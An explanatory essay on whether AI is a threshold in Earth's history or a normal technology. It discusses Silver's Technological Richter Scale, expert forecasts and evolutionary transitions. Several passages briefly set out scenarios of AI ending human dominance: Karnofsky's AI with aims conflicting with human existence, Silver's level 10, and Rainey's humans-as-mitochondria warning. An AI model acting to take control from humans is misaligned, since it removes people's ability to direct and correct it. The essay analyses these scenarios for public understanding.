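# Is AI a Threshold in Planetary History or Another Technology?

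## What is claimed when AI is called a threshold event?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, reasoning or recognising a face. AI has improved fast since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the people who study it disagree about what kind of event this is. Some hold the normal-technology view, which compares AI to electricity, the car and the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, and through firms, courts and governments that humans still control. Others hold the threshold view that advanced AI would open a new period in the history of the planet, and they compare this to the start of farming and the rise of humans.

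Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the first view its name in April 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Robert Wright argues for the second in *The God Test* (Simon & Schuster, 2026). He thinks people who compare AI with the last century or two of inventions are using too short a timescale and should look back over a few billion years of life on Earth.

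People who consider AI a threshold and people who consider it another technology can accept the same facts. Thompson (2026) observed in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked exposed. An informed person could conclude that AI is in its early years as a technology like electricity. Someone who expects a threshold could accept every figure but reply that they all predate AI systems that can build better AI systems by themselves, a step that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance of happening by 2028.

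The abilities of AI systems in December 2026 are uneven. In mathematics they have exceeded almost everyone's forecasts. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs a day later. OpenAI had solved another of the most prestigious problems, Navier–Stokes, in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics,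 and quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's label for it, "jagged AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can, and "jagged" means that its abilities have gaps. The gaps show in office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including newer leaders, tried the tasks and none met the standard for an employee.

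The Riemann proof drew two opposite readings within days. The safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the warning sign that people had named in advance, and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) relayed the question of whether superintelligence had begun. Williams takes that possibility seriously but offers another: the kind of intelligence that proves such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch's results fit the second reading better for now. But the proof and the office tasks are both evidence about AI's abilities, while the claim that AI is a threshold is mostly about its consequences, so people can agree about the abilities and still disagree about the consequences.

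### Four terms

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy and that leads to many further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and the steam engine and the computer are others. These technologies start with much room for improvement and often raise productivity only after people have developed complementary inventions. People who hold either view can call AI a general-purpose technology, because the term implies no particular speed and no upper limit on importance.

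*Transformative AI* is a stronger term. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that sets off a transition matching or exceeding "the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition depends only on the AI's effect, so a collection of narrow programs would qualify if it brought about such a transition, but a highly intelligent machine that nobody used would not. This makes the term vague, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) complain in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is unclear what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

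*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the idea as incoherent as it is usually framed. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. In the version Wright describes, an AI modifies its own algorithms, which makes it better at modifying them, and the cycle speeds up until it no longer makes sense to speak of a rate of advance. Many writers use "the singularity" for the point where this begins.

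The last three terms are distinct, but people often conflate them because an explosion would be the quickest way to reach superintelligence, and superintelligence would be an obvious cause of a transformation. A transformation could happen without either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find it plausible that change on the scale of the industrial revolution could come without fully human-level AI, for instance from many separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks, or from systems that automate large parts of scientific research.

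### How much change counts as transformative?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also tried to reduce the vagueness. They sort AI into three levels by the change it could cause, and match each level to a historical precedent.

| Level | The change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, but mainly within one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on warfare |
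| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to touch most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to radically change the measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The labels need care, because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row of the table and not the middle one.

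Every level requires *practical irreversibility*, meaning that no group could reverse the change even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because trying to eliminate it now would very likely kill enormous numbers of people by disrupting health care and trade. *Breadth* separates the first level from the second. Nuclear technology is at the first level because it changed only a few domains, while electricity is at the second because it changed almost all of them. *Extremity*, the size of the change relative to its time, separates the second level from the third. World output and the capacity to make war both rose sharply around the industrial revolution, and no single technology before or since has changed such measures as much.

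No invention has ever reached the top level alone. The historical cases came from clusters of technologies interacting with each other and with society, which may seem to count against the threshold view of AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is arguably a cluster already, since one underlying method yields language systems, computer vision and robots that learn. Their answer removes the objection in principle but gives no positive reason to expect AI to reach the top level.

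Their definitions don't cover how fast the change happens or who is in charge afterwards, though both are central to what people mean when they call AI a threshold. They treat speed as an open question, but suggest that AI could have an effect as large as electricity's in much less time because it runs on information technology that people already have.

### Five claims in one

Wright expects the AI revolution to be the most abruptly dramatic transformation in the history of the species. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, he listed the fronts on which he expects it: "economic, cultural, political, personal, family, psychological and so on". Statements like these assert several things in one breath. Taken apart, the threshold view contains five claims:

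1. AI's effects would be very large.
2. They would reach many parts of life at once.
3. They would come faster than institutions adapt.
4. They could not be undone.
5. They would end the position of humans as the species that directs events on Earth.

Electricity and nuclear weapons show that a technology can fit some of these claims without fitting the others. Electricity's effects were very large, as broad as those of any invention, and practically irreversible, but they came slowly. Electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners redesigned their factories around it. Nuclear weapons had sudden but narrower effects. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and used two in August, and great powers have had to calculate differently about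 war ever since, but the bomb did not reorganise farming, schooling or family life. So even if AI will affect everything, it may not do so soon, and a sudden breakthrough in AI would be poor evidence that its effects will be broad.

The fourth claim is weaker than it sounds if "could not be undone" means only what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean by it. By their test, electricity and nuclear weapons are both irreversible, and a defender of the normal-technology view can grant that AI will be too. To distinguish AI from them, the claim has to be about a deeper kind of lock-in, in which the people or machines in control at one moment fix how things go from then on. Karnofsky makes such a claim in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks that whatever becomes the main force in world events could create civilisations stable enough to last for billions of years,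 and that those running the expansion into space might be able to determine which values prevail. This claim needs far more evidence than the claim that nobody will be able to switch the technology off.

Karnofsky also states the fifth claim outright. He sees a good chance that technologies developed this century will cause humans in their present form to stop being the main force in world events. He says it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad. His candidates for the new main force include digital people (minds that run on computers) and AI whose aims conflict with human existence.

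The threshold view compares AI to both the start of farming and the rise of humans, and the second, larger comparison depends on this fifth claim. If only the first four claims are true, the result would be something like the industrial revolution in a shorter time, with people still making the decisions at the end of it. That would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and deserve comparison with the start of farming. It would not match the rise of humans, which was distinctive because one species came to direct what happened to the others.

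### What "normal" means, and the views in between

The normal-technology view still treats AI as important. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), written after many readers had taken the essay's title as dismissive, they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They expect profound effects, including some that nobody will foresee, and they describe their expectations about jobs as toward the aggressive end of what economists predict. Of the five claims, they accept the one about breadth and much of the one about size. They reject the third because they think effects arrive when people put a technology to use, and the fifth because they see AI as a tool that people can and should keep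 under control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change has never depended on AI being weak, so the Riemann proof need not change their view. They wrote in the guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor should a disappointing product make anyone less sceptical.

They doubt, however, that there is much room for a stable position between theirs and the expectation of imminent superintelligence. They argue that each is a worldview with its own account of how technology affects society, and that a person who mixes parts of both risks contradiction. The warning is fair about careless mixtures but too strong as a general rule, because their economic and safety arguments in the same guide overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

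Steve Newman holds one of the clearest intermediate positions. He has spent much of his newsletter arguing that people overestimate AI's near-term effects. But in Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, he rates a sufficiently advanced AI at 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ten-point scale for the disruption an invention causes. That puts it level with the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. He expects this within 50 years, conceivably much sooner. He reconciles these views with the idea of a tipping point, where a small difference has a large effect. For example, a virus that infects 0.9 people per case dies out, but one that infects 1.1 can sweep through a population. Newman suggests that AI's tipping point may come when machines become more adaptable than people, so that when a job disappears, AI can learn the next one before the displaced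 worker does. He accepts that obstacles such as regulation and politics exist, but not that they will hold forever. His view is consistent but hard to test early, because average growth today fits both a world approaching the tipping point and the normal-technology view.

Others divide the claims differently. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, sketches a scenario that differs from Newman's mainly in speed. In it, a structural shift of the kind historians usually trace over centuries is visible within a single lifetime, which is too fast for familiar policy tools but slow enough to prepare for. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its irreversible and global risks, to the industrial revolution in how it reorganises work, and to the personal computer and the internet in its continuity with what came before. He accepts a version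 of the fourth claim but holds that societies eventually brought every past disruption under new norms and institutions. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), objects to the "normal" comparison on the grounds that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, a point that none of the five claims covers.

Even Wright does not accept the whole list, because he sees the fifth claim as a danger that people can still avoid. He told Lichtenberg that the outcome depends on whether people can come together as a global community, and he writes in his book that they could live in freedom among extremely capable machines.

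*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the normal-technology view fits its name. Its writer, who is unsure of having understood the view, takes Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades toward systems that can substitute for humans in much of what humans do. If so, the post concludes, "normal" is the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by predicting that people will move to other tasks as machines take over existing ones, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Whether that answer is enough depends on how long the people controlling AI would still make the decisions that matter.

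## What does the earthquake comparison measure?

Newman rates advanced AI 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge* (2024). Silver modelled it on the earthquake scale that the seismologist Charles Richter introduced in 1935. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter essay *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024) quotes the levels in full.

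| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | Someone acts on the idea but never spreads it | A better way to brine a chicken, known to one family |
| 3 | The idea enters the record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | Any invention that sells |
| 5 | Commercial success and importance within a category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading windshield wipers |
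| 6 | Disruption of one field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with measurable effects on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | A permanent change in the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
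| 10 | A new epoch, which alters the fate of the planet as well as that of humanity | AI taking the dominant position from humans, or another form of singularity |

Silver's precedent for a 10 is the Holocene, the current geological epoch, which he describes as the period when humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth. By this standard, an AI that made everyone rich but left people in charge of a recognisable world might rate only a 9. To reach 10, it would have to end human dominance or change the world about as drastically in some other way.

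### Ten times bigger, ten times rarer

Silver takes two features from seismology. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the size of the event, and big events are rarer than small ones.

On the first point he writes that a magnitude 7 earthquake is "ten times more powerful" than a 6. This is right about the waves and wrong about the energy. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, a whole step means a tenfold increase in the amplitude of the waves that an instrument records, but about 32 times as much energy. The 32 follows from how seismologists now calculate the magnitude of large earthquakes. They multiply the rigidity of the rock by the area of fault that slipped and the distance it moved. This gives the seismic moment, M₀, which they convert to a magnitude:

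Mw = ⅔ (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

When the magnitude rises by 1, log₁₀ M₀ rises by 1.5, so the seismic moment M₀ grows by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. The energy released grows roughly in proportion to the moment. From magnitude 7 to magnitude 10, the amplitude of the waves therefore grows a thousandfold and the energy about 32,000-fold.

The second feature is known to seismologists as the Gutenberg–Richter law:

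log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a region over some period, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each increase of one in magnitude.

Together, the two features make Silver's slip about energy matter. If each level of technology is ten times as big as the one below and ten times as rare, all the 6s in history add up to as much change as all the 7s or all the 8s. If each level is 32 times as big and still ten times as rare, its total is about three times that of the level below, and a few of the largest technologies account for most of the change technology has caused. Silver gives no evidence for choosing between these two pictures of history.

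The rarity rule also predicts how often each level should occur. If a 7 comes once a decade, as Silver's description of that level implies, an 8 should come once a century, a 9 once a millennium and a 10 once in ten thousand years. The 10s fit his own history well, because he counts one in about twelve thousand years. The 8s fit less well. Electricity, cars and the internet all arrived between 1882, when Edison opened his generating station, and the 1990s. If inventions of that size arrived at random once a century, three or more would fall in a span of 110 years about one time in ten, which is unusual but plausible. Nuclear weapons, which Silver rates a 9, came in the same span, and four or more inventions at level 8 or above would occur less than 3 percent of the time. Silver offers his 8s only as examples, so a full list would probably be longer.

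Either big inventions have become more frequent, or people overrate the ones they grew up with. Either way, the timetable is an unreliable guide to AI. Silver's list gives no sign of a steady rate, so a sceptic can't use it to argue that a 10 is a once-in-ten-thousand-years event and therefore very unlikely this century.

Real earthquakes don't follow the rule at the largest magnitudes either. USGS's *Can megaquakes really happen* says that earthquakes of magnitude 10 or larger cannot happen, because no known fault is long enough. The largest on record, in Chile in 1960, reached 9.5. The agency estimates that a magnitude 10 earthquake would need about 14,000 kilometres of fault to slip by an average of 30 metres. Extrapolating from the frequency of smaller earthquakes is therefore misleading at magnitude 10. Seismologists know this only because they understand what limits an earthquake's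 size, and nobody has a comparable theory of what limits the effects of a technology.

### Who decides the score?

Like Silver's scale, earthquake magnitude has no physical units. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Magnitude and Intensity* explains that it is a relative measure with no meaningful zero. But seismologists can record ground motion, correct it for distance and compare it with a reference earthquake. Silver has no comparable measurement, and his levels don't follow a single quantity. The lowest four are stages in the life of an invention, and filing a patent doesn't make an idea ten times as important. The middle levels are about sales and disruption, while the top one is largely about who or what controls the planet.

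The placements are therefore judgements, and they can differ widely. Silver puts the blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thinks this is absurd. He ran polls comparing the blockchain with various 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it to a low 6 at best. Microwave ovens then lost to the 7s, and electricity beat both cars and the internet, its supposed equals. He also cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, against a total market value of $2 trillion for cryptocurrencies. That comparison is shakier than the polls, since one figure adds up benefits over decades and the other is the price of an asset on a given day. The polls can rank inventions, but they can't show that a 7 is ten times a 6. If it is, Silver and Mowshowitz disagree about the blockchain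 by roughly a factor of ten.

A deeper problem is that Silver scores cars and electricity by what they did, but nuclear weapons partly by what they might have done. He concedes that the weapons' effect on daily life isn't obvious to someone who lives under a superpower's protection, but puts them at 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who treat breadth separately, reverse the order, with nuclear weapons on the lowest level of their scheme and electricity one above. Both orders are defensible, because combining size and breadth in a single number means deciding how much weight to give each. The choice between actual and possible effects matters even more for AI. If possible effects count, anyone who thinks AI could destroy humanity can give it a 9 today. If only actual effects count, its score has to wait until those effects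 appear, as with electricity, which a fair judge in 1900 would have put well below 8.

Silver's scale resembles earthquake intensity more closely than it resembles Richter's magnitude scale. An earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities, which describe how strongly the ground shook at each place. Intensity was traditionally a subjective measure based on people's reports of shaking and damage, and it depends on the earthquake's depth and the local soil as well as its size. According to USGS, the magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake in California shook a wider area more intensely than the magnitude 6.8 Nisqually earthquake because it was closer to the surface. Silver scores how people feel the effects of an invention, and those effects also vary from place to place. He notes that someone in Ukraine might feel differently about nuclear weapons. An intensity scale for AI would be closer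 to how people experience a new technology, because it would give a programmer and a plumber different scores in the same year.

### What forecasters do with it

Despite these faults, the scale is useful. Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review* of *On the Edge*, praises it for getting people to say where they would place AI. Two people can argue at length about whether AI is dangerous before they notice that one expects an 8 and the other a 10.

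In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. They told the experts that the answers would never be scored, because the question is "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for the best reasoning instead. In the first round, in mid-2025, the experts gave a 63 percent chance to level 8 or above and 32 percent to level 9 or above. Members of the public gave 43 and 22 percent.

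Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a second round of forecasts, from April and May 2026. The experts gave level 8 a 35 percent probability, level 9 24 percent and level 10 11 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave almost the same figures. Among experts who answered in both rounds, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

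The average of about 8, which suggests that AI will be comparable to electricity, understates the expected impact because the scale is logarithmic. If level 8 has an impact of 1, level 9 has an impact of 10 and level 10 an impact of 100. Weighted by the experts' probabilities, level 8 contributes 0.35 to the expected impact, level 9 contributes 2.4 and level 10 contributes 11. The total is close to 14, which corresponds to a level of about 9.1, and four-fifths of it comes from level 10, which the experts consider unlikely. The panel's most likely outcome therefore supports the normal-technology view, but the expected impact depends mostly on whether the threshold view is right. This calculation assumes that each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and people may not assign levels that way.

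No event will show whether the forecasts were good either, such as whether 24 percent for level 9 was too high or too low. By contrast, in 2025 the median expert on the same panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast now looks too low, because two of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes, were solved in 2026.

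### Where the metaphor breaks

Earthquakes are short, and their damage generally decreases with distance from the fault. The 1960 earthquake in Chile shook the ground for ten minutes, according to Live Science's *How big is the largest possible earthquake?*. Electricity's effects were slow and eventually reached nearly everywhere. Silver's scale measures the size of a disruption but not how long it takes. A disruption spread over a century would score the same as one of equal size that took ten years, though people would have far less time to adjust to the second.

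Researchers can measure abruptness separately, in years of progress. Grace (2020), writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and calculated how many years of earlier progress each jump equaled. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century's progress at once on some measure. This is good evidence that technologies can jump, but a jump on one technical measure may have little effect on society, so Grace's measure can't replace Silver's levels.

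Earthquakes and inventions also have different causes. An earthquake releases much of the strain that has built up in rock, but inventions accumulate. AI runs on electricity and spread through the internet, two of Silver's 8s, so it is hard to say how much of its effect is due to them. An invention can also lead to others with larger effects than its own, whereas aftershocks are smaller than the main shock.

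Most importantly, people can't choose whether an earthquake happens. They can only prepare for one, by learning where the hazards are and putting up stronger buildings. With a technology, people choose whether to fund, build, sell and use it, and at each of these points they can also delay, redesign or refuse it. Calling AI an earthquake risks treating those choices as already made. Mowshowitz would answer that competition leaves people less choice than they think, since whoever declines to hand work to AI will lose to someone who does. That may turn out to be true, but it is a claim about markets and governments, so it needs evidence about them, which seismology can't supply.

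### Does a 9 lead straight to a 10?

Mowshowitz argues that AI is unlikely to stay at level 9 for long, barring "some miracle of physics". Writing in September 2024, when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, he thought AI would eventually reach 8 even if the models never improved much. He expected about 8.5 with the improvements he was confident of, and a 9 with any substantial advance beyond those. But he reasons that an AI capable enough for a 9 would probably be a superintelligence already or be able to help people build one, and he rates the creation of things smarter than humans as a 10 even if humans keep control.

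This argument works if AI reaches 9 by becoming more capable. The best reply is that it could get there by spreading. Silver's levels describe effects, and a technology can have enormous effects without being able to design its successor, as the printing press, a 9, did. The many separate AI services that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe could also reach 9 without a superintelligence among them. Mowshowitz has to assume that spread alone would take AI no higher than about 8.5, and he gives no argument for that limit.

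Events since 2024 slightly support the reply. Models that prove the Riemann hypothesis are surely a substantial advance on GPT-4, yet growth and unemployment still look ordinary. Mowshowitz can say that the effects are still coming. If so, AI's effects lag behind its abilities, and the same lag could separate a 9 from a 10. The institute's experts seem to allow for such a lag. They give AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or above by 2040 but only an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10, so if it reaches 9 by then, they think it is about twice as likely to still be at 9 as to have reached 10.

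Such a gap could last for decades, even in a scenario designed to show that the obstacles to AI give way. Newman thinks that regulation and politics can only delay AI, and his Second Thoughts essay sketches a way around them. In 2055 someone lands ten thousand robots on Ceres, the largest asteroid, where they build more robots without needing permits or displacing workers. Their number doubles every year until 2065 and every six months after that, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is correct, and the scenario is a fair answer to anyone who thinks obstacles on Earth must hold forever. It is a weaker answer on timing, because the project starts with a trillion-dollar launch and thirty years of advances in materials, all of which has to happen on Earth, among the obstacles that the robots later escape.

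### Silver's own odds

Silver is less sure than Mowshowitz that AI will go to the top of the scale. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, he said he didn't take superhuman general intelligence for granted, and divided the future roughly into three:

- 25 percent that AI "blows our socks off" on a relatively short timeline
- 25 percent that it does so later, after one to three decades
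- 50 percent that it is a very important technology but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across a broad range of fields

He didn't assign levels to these outcomes. But he described the last one as more important than the internet or the car, both of which he rates as 8s in his book, so even his less dramatic half lies in the high 8s or above. His first two outcomes differ only in timing, which he had to add separately because his scale doesn't measure it.

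It also doesn't measure whether the disruption is good or bad. Silver drew a separate chart for that, in which a 10 has even odds of turning out very well or very badly. Mowshowitz agrees that a 10 would go to one extreme or the other but thinks the odds are worse than even. In his view, competition would push people to hand over more and more to AI systems even if those systems did what their owners wanted.

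Silver returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on his site, Silver Bulletin, responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman had announced in "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started", and Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* had already accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. Silver objects to the word "gentle" because he expects "profound and unpredictable political impacts". This is compatible with his remark to ChinaTalk that politics is among the fields most resistant to AI solutions, since a technology can disrupt politics without being able to solve political problems. One commenter on the site liked the premise but asked whether he meant a new party structure or something like the French Revolution.

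## Would AI belong among the thresholds in Earth's history?

Silver's level 10 is for inventions that start a new epoch in the planet's history, but he gives no test for whether an invention has done so. Scholars in other fields have proposed several. Biologists look for the points at which separate organisms merged into new ones. Big historians, who treat everything since the Big Bang as one story, look for rises in complexity. Planetary scientists look for changes in how a world uses energy, and geologists have formal rules for dividing up time. AI easily passes some of these tests and completely fails others.

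### How separate organisms become one

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of a *major evolutionary transition* in 1995, with two criteria. One is a change in how living things store and transmit information. The other is that organisms that could once reproduce alone can afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. Their eight transitions include the genetic code, the complex cell, sex, multicellular bodies, insect colonies and human language.

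Multicellular life is a good case to work through. A single-celled organism reproduces by dividing. If the daughter cells stay attached, the clump is harder for a predator to eat, but a cell that takes the benefits of the clump without contributing can outbreed its neighbours. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, explain how evolution gets past this conflict. They use Hamilton's rule, by which natural selection favours helping a relative when

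rB − C > 0

Here C is the reproductive success the helper loses, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. When a clump grows from one cell, its members are genetic copies of each other and r is 1. Any help that gives the relative more than the helper loses then spreads the helper's genes, even if the helper never reproduces. Cells can therefore begin to specialise. In some volvocine algae, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat. West and colleagues consider the transition complete when the parts can't reproduce without each other and hardly any conflict remains among them. Some slime moulds meet neither condition. Their cells live separately until conditions turn harsh, and then cells from different families gather, which makes cheating possible.

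Biologists have reproduced the early steps toward multicellular life with yeast. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared "snowflake" yeast, whose clusters grow from a single cell, with "floc" yeast, whose cells clump together with others. Every day the researchers selected first for fast growth and then for fast sinking, which favours large groups. Floc yeast improved almost entirely by growing faster, while snowflake yeast improved mainly through the survival of its groups. Selection on snowflake yeast had therefore begun to act more on the group than on the cell. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes a longer experiment in which snowflake yeast grown without oxygen formed clusters visible to the naked eye within about 3,000 generations. The clusters were at first weaker than gelatin but became as strong as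 wood.

The first steps toward a multicellular body are fairly easy, but they rarely change the world. *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* reports well over 25 separate origins of multicellularity among organisms with complex cells, and only a few of those lineages came to dominate their ecosystems. Dominance also took a very long time. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* describes fossils three times as old as the dominance of plants and animals, which began about 540 million years ago. A major transition, as biologists use the term, is a change in what counts as an organism, and it can go a billion years, or forever, without much effect on the planet.

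Biologists also disagree about the information criterion. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, would drop it because he finds the idea of a change in how organisms transmit information unclear, and thinks only the merging criterion picks out events similar enough for one theory to explain. Szathmáry has defended keeping both criteria because a new kind of organism usually needs a new information system. When a liver cell divides, for example, its daughter cells have to inherit the instruction to be liver cells as well as the genes.

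The dispute matters for AI because the threshold view compares AI to the rise of humans, which was not a major transition by the strict criterion. Okasha's version removes language from the list. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* likewise notes that language doesn't merge free-living creatures into a larger one. West and colleagues go further and name humans among the species that have not made a transition, because people depend too little on their groups and have too much conflict within them.

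### Could people and AI merge?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think AI might one day meet even the strict criterion. In a 2025 article, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they argue that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual. They compare this to the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, they think this could happen through growing dependence, as AI systems structure what people do and shape how they think.

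Dependence alone wouldn't be enough, because natural selection can only shape a partnership that has descendants. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways in which people and AI might become entangled:

- AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change which people do well.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with people.
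- Every child receives an AI system derived from those of its parents, so that the pairing of human and AI passes down the generations.

Today's language models fit the first description. Companies retrain and update them, but the models have no offspring. Rainey thinks such systems can influence human evolution without becoming part of a new organism. The other two arrangements would produce lineages of human–AI pairs, which could vary, inherit traits and compete as units.

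Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects to similar claims about human societies. Natural selection can favour things that last, grow or reproduce, but it builds complex adaptations only through reproduction. Societies mostly last and grow. Their members may be unable to live apart, but that doesn't mean the society reproduces. If the objection holds for societies in general, it also holds for one that relies heavily on AI.

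Rainey's account contains a possible way around this. Firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm kept its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and produce a firm much like the parent. Competition would then act on families of firms and favour employees who fitted in with the AI. Franchises already copy a manual and a brand, so the new part would be copying the judgement of experienced staff as well.

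In every known transition the parts lost much of their independence. One of the two microbes behind the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and controls the rest. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that having invented AI would not protect them. This is a slow, biological version of the claim that humans will stop directing events on Earth. If human–AI pairs reproduced only when people did, each generation would take decades, and selection usually needs many generations. Lineages of firms could evolve faster, but they are still hypothetical.

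### A third carrier of information

The case for AI is much stronger if information counts. *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, an April 2026 article by the Stanford physicist Xiao-Liang Qi, divides Earth's history by what carried its most complex information. The first carriers were DNA and RNA, which let useful traits outlive the organisms that had them and improvements build up over generations. Language then let people pass on experience without waiting for their genes to change, and culture began to evolve far faster than bodies. Qi thinks AI is the third carrier.

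On this account, AI makes know-how copyable. Books have long spread explicit knowledge, but much of what an expert can do never gets written down. A physics paper reports the result but usually leaves out the failed attempts, the practical tricks and how to tell a discovery from a mistake, so a student has to spend years working alongside someone who knows. A language model learns some of this from the enormous record of how people explain things and solve problems, and its makers can then run as many copies as they have computers for.

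Printing and software also copy information, and nobody lists them beside DNA. Qi argues that language models differ because a person still had to interpret a book, and an ordinary program can only follow steps that somebody has spelled out. This does separate language models from earlier machines, but how far is less clear, and Qi writes only that know-how can be encoded "at least in part". No model met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's office tasks, which suggests that models still lack a good deal of ordinary professional judgement.

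Language was a new carrier of information even though it depended on brains that genes had built, so AI could be one too, even though it learned nearly everything from human language. It matters more whether information can build up in the new carrier without going back through the old one. People improved their recipes for bread without any change in their genes. The equivalent for AI would be systems that learn from each other's work and keep improving on it without a person following the steps. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a faint sign of this. Computers can check its 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. But people still chose the problem, built the model and wanted the answer. Qi, too, thinks AI will need to learn continuously and draw on a diversity of ideas before it can play a meaningful part in original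 discovery.

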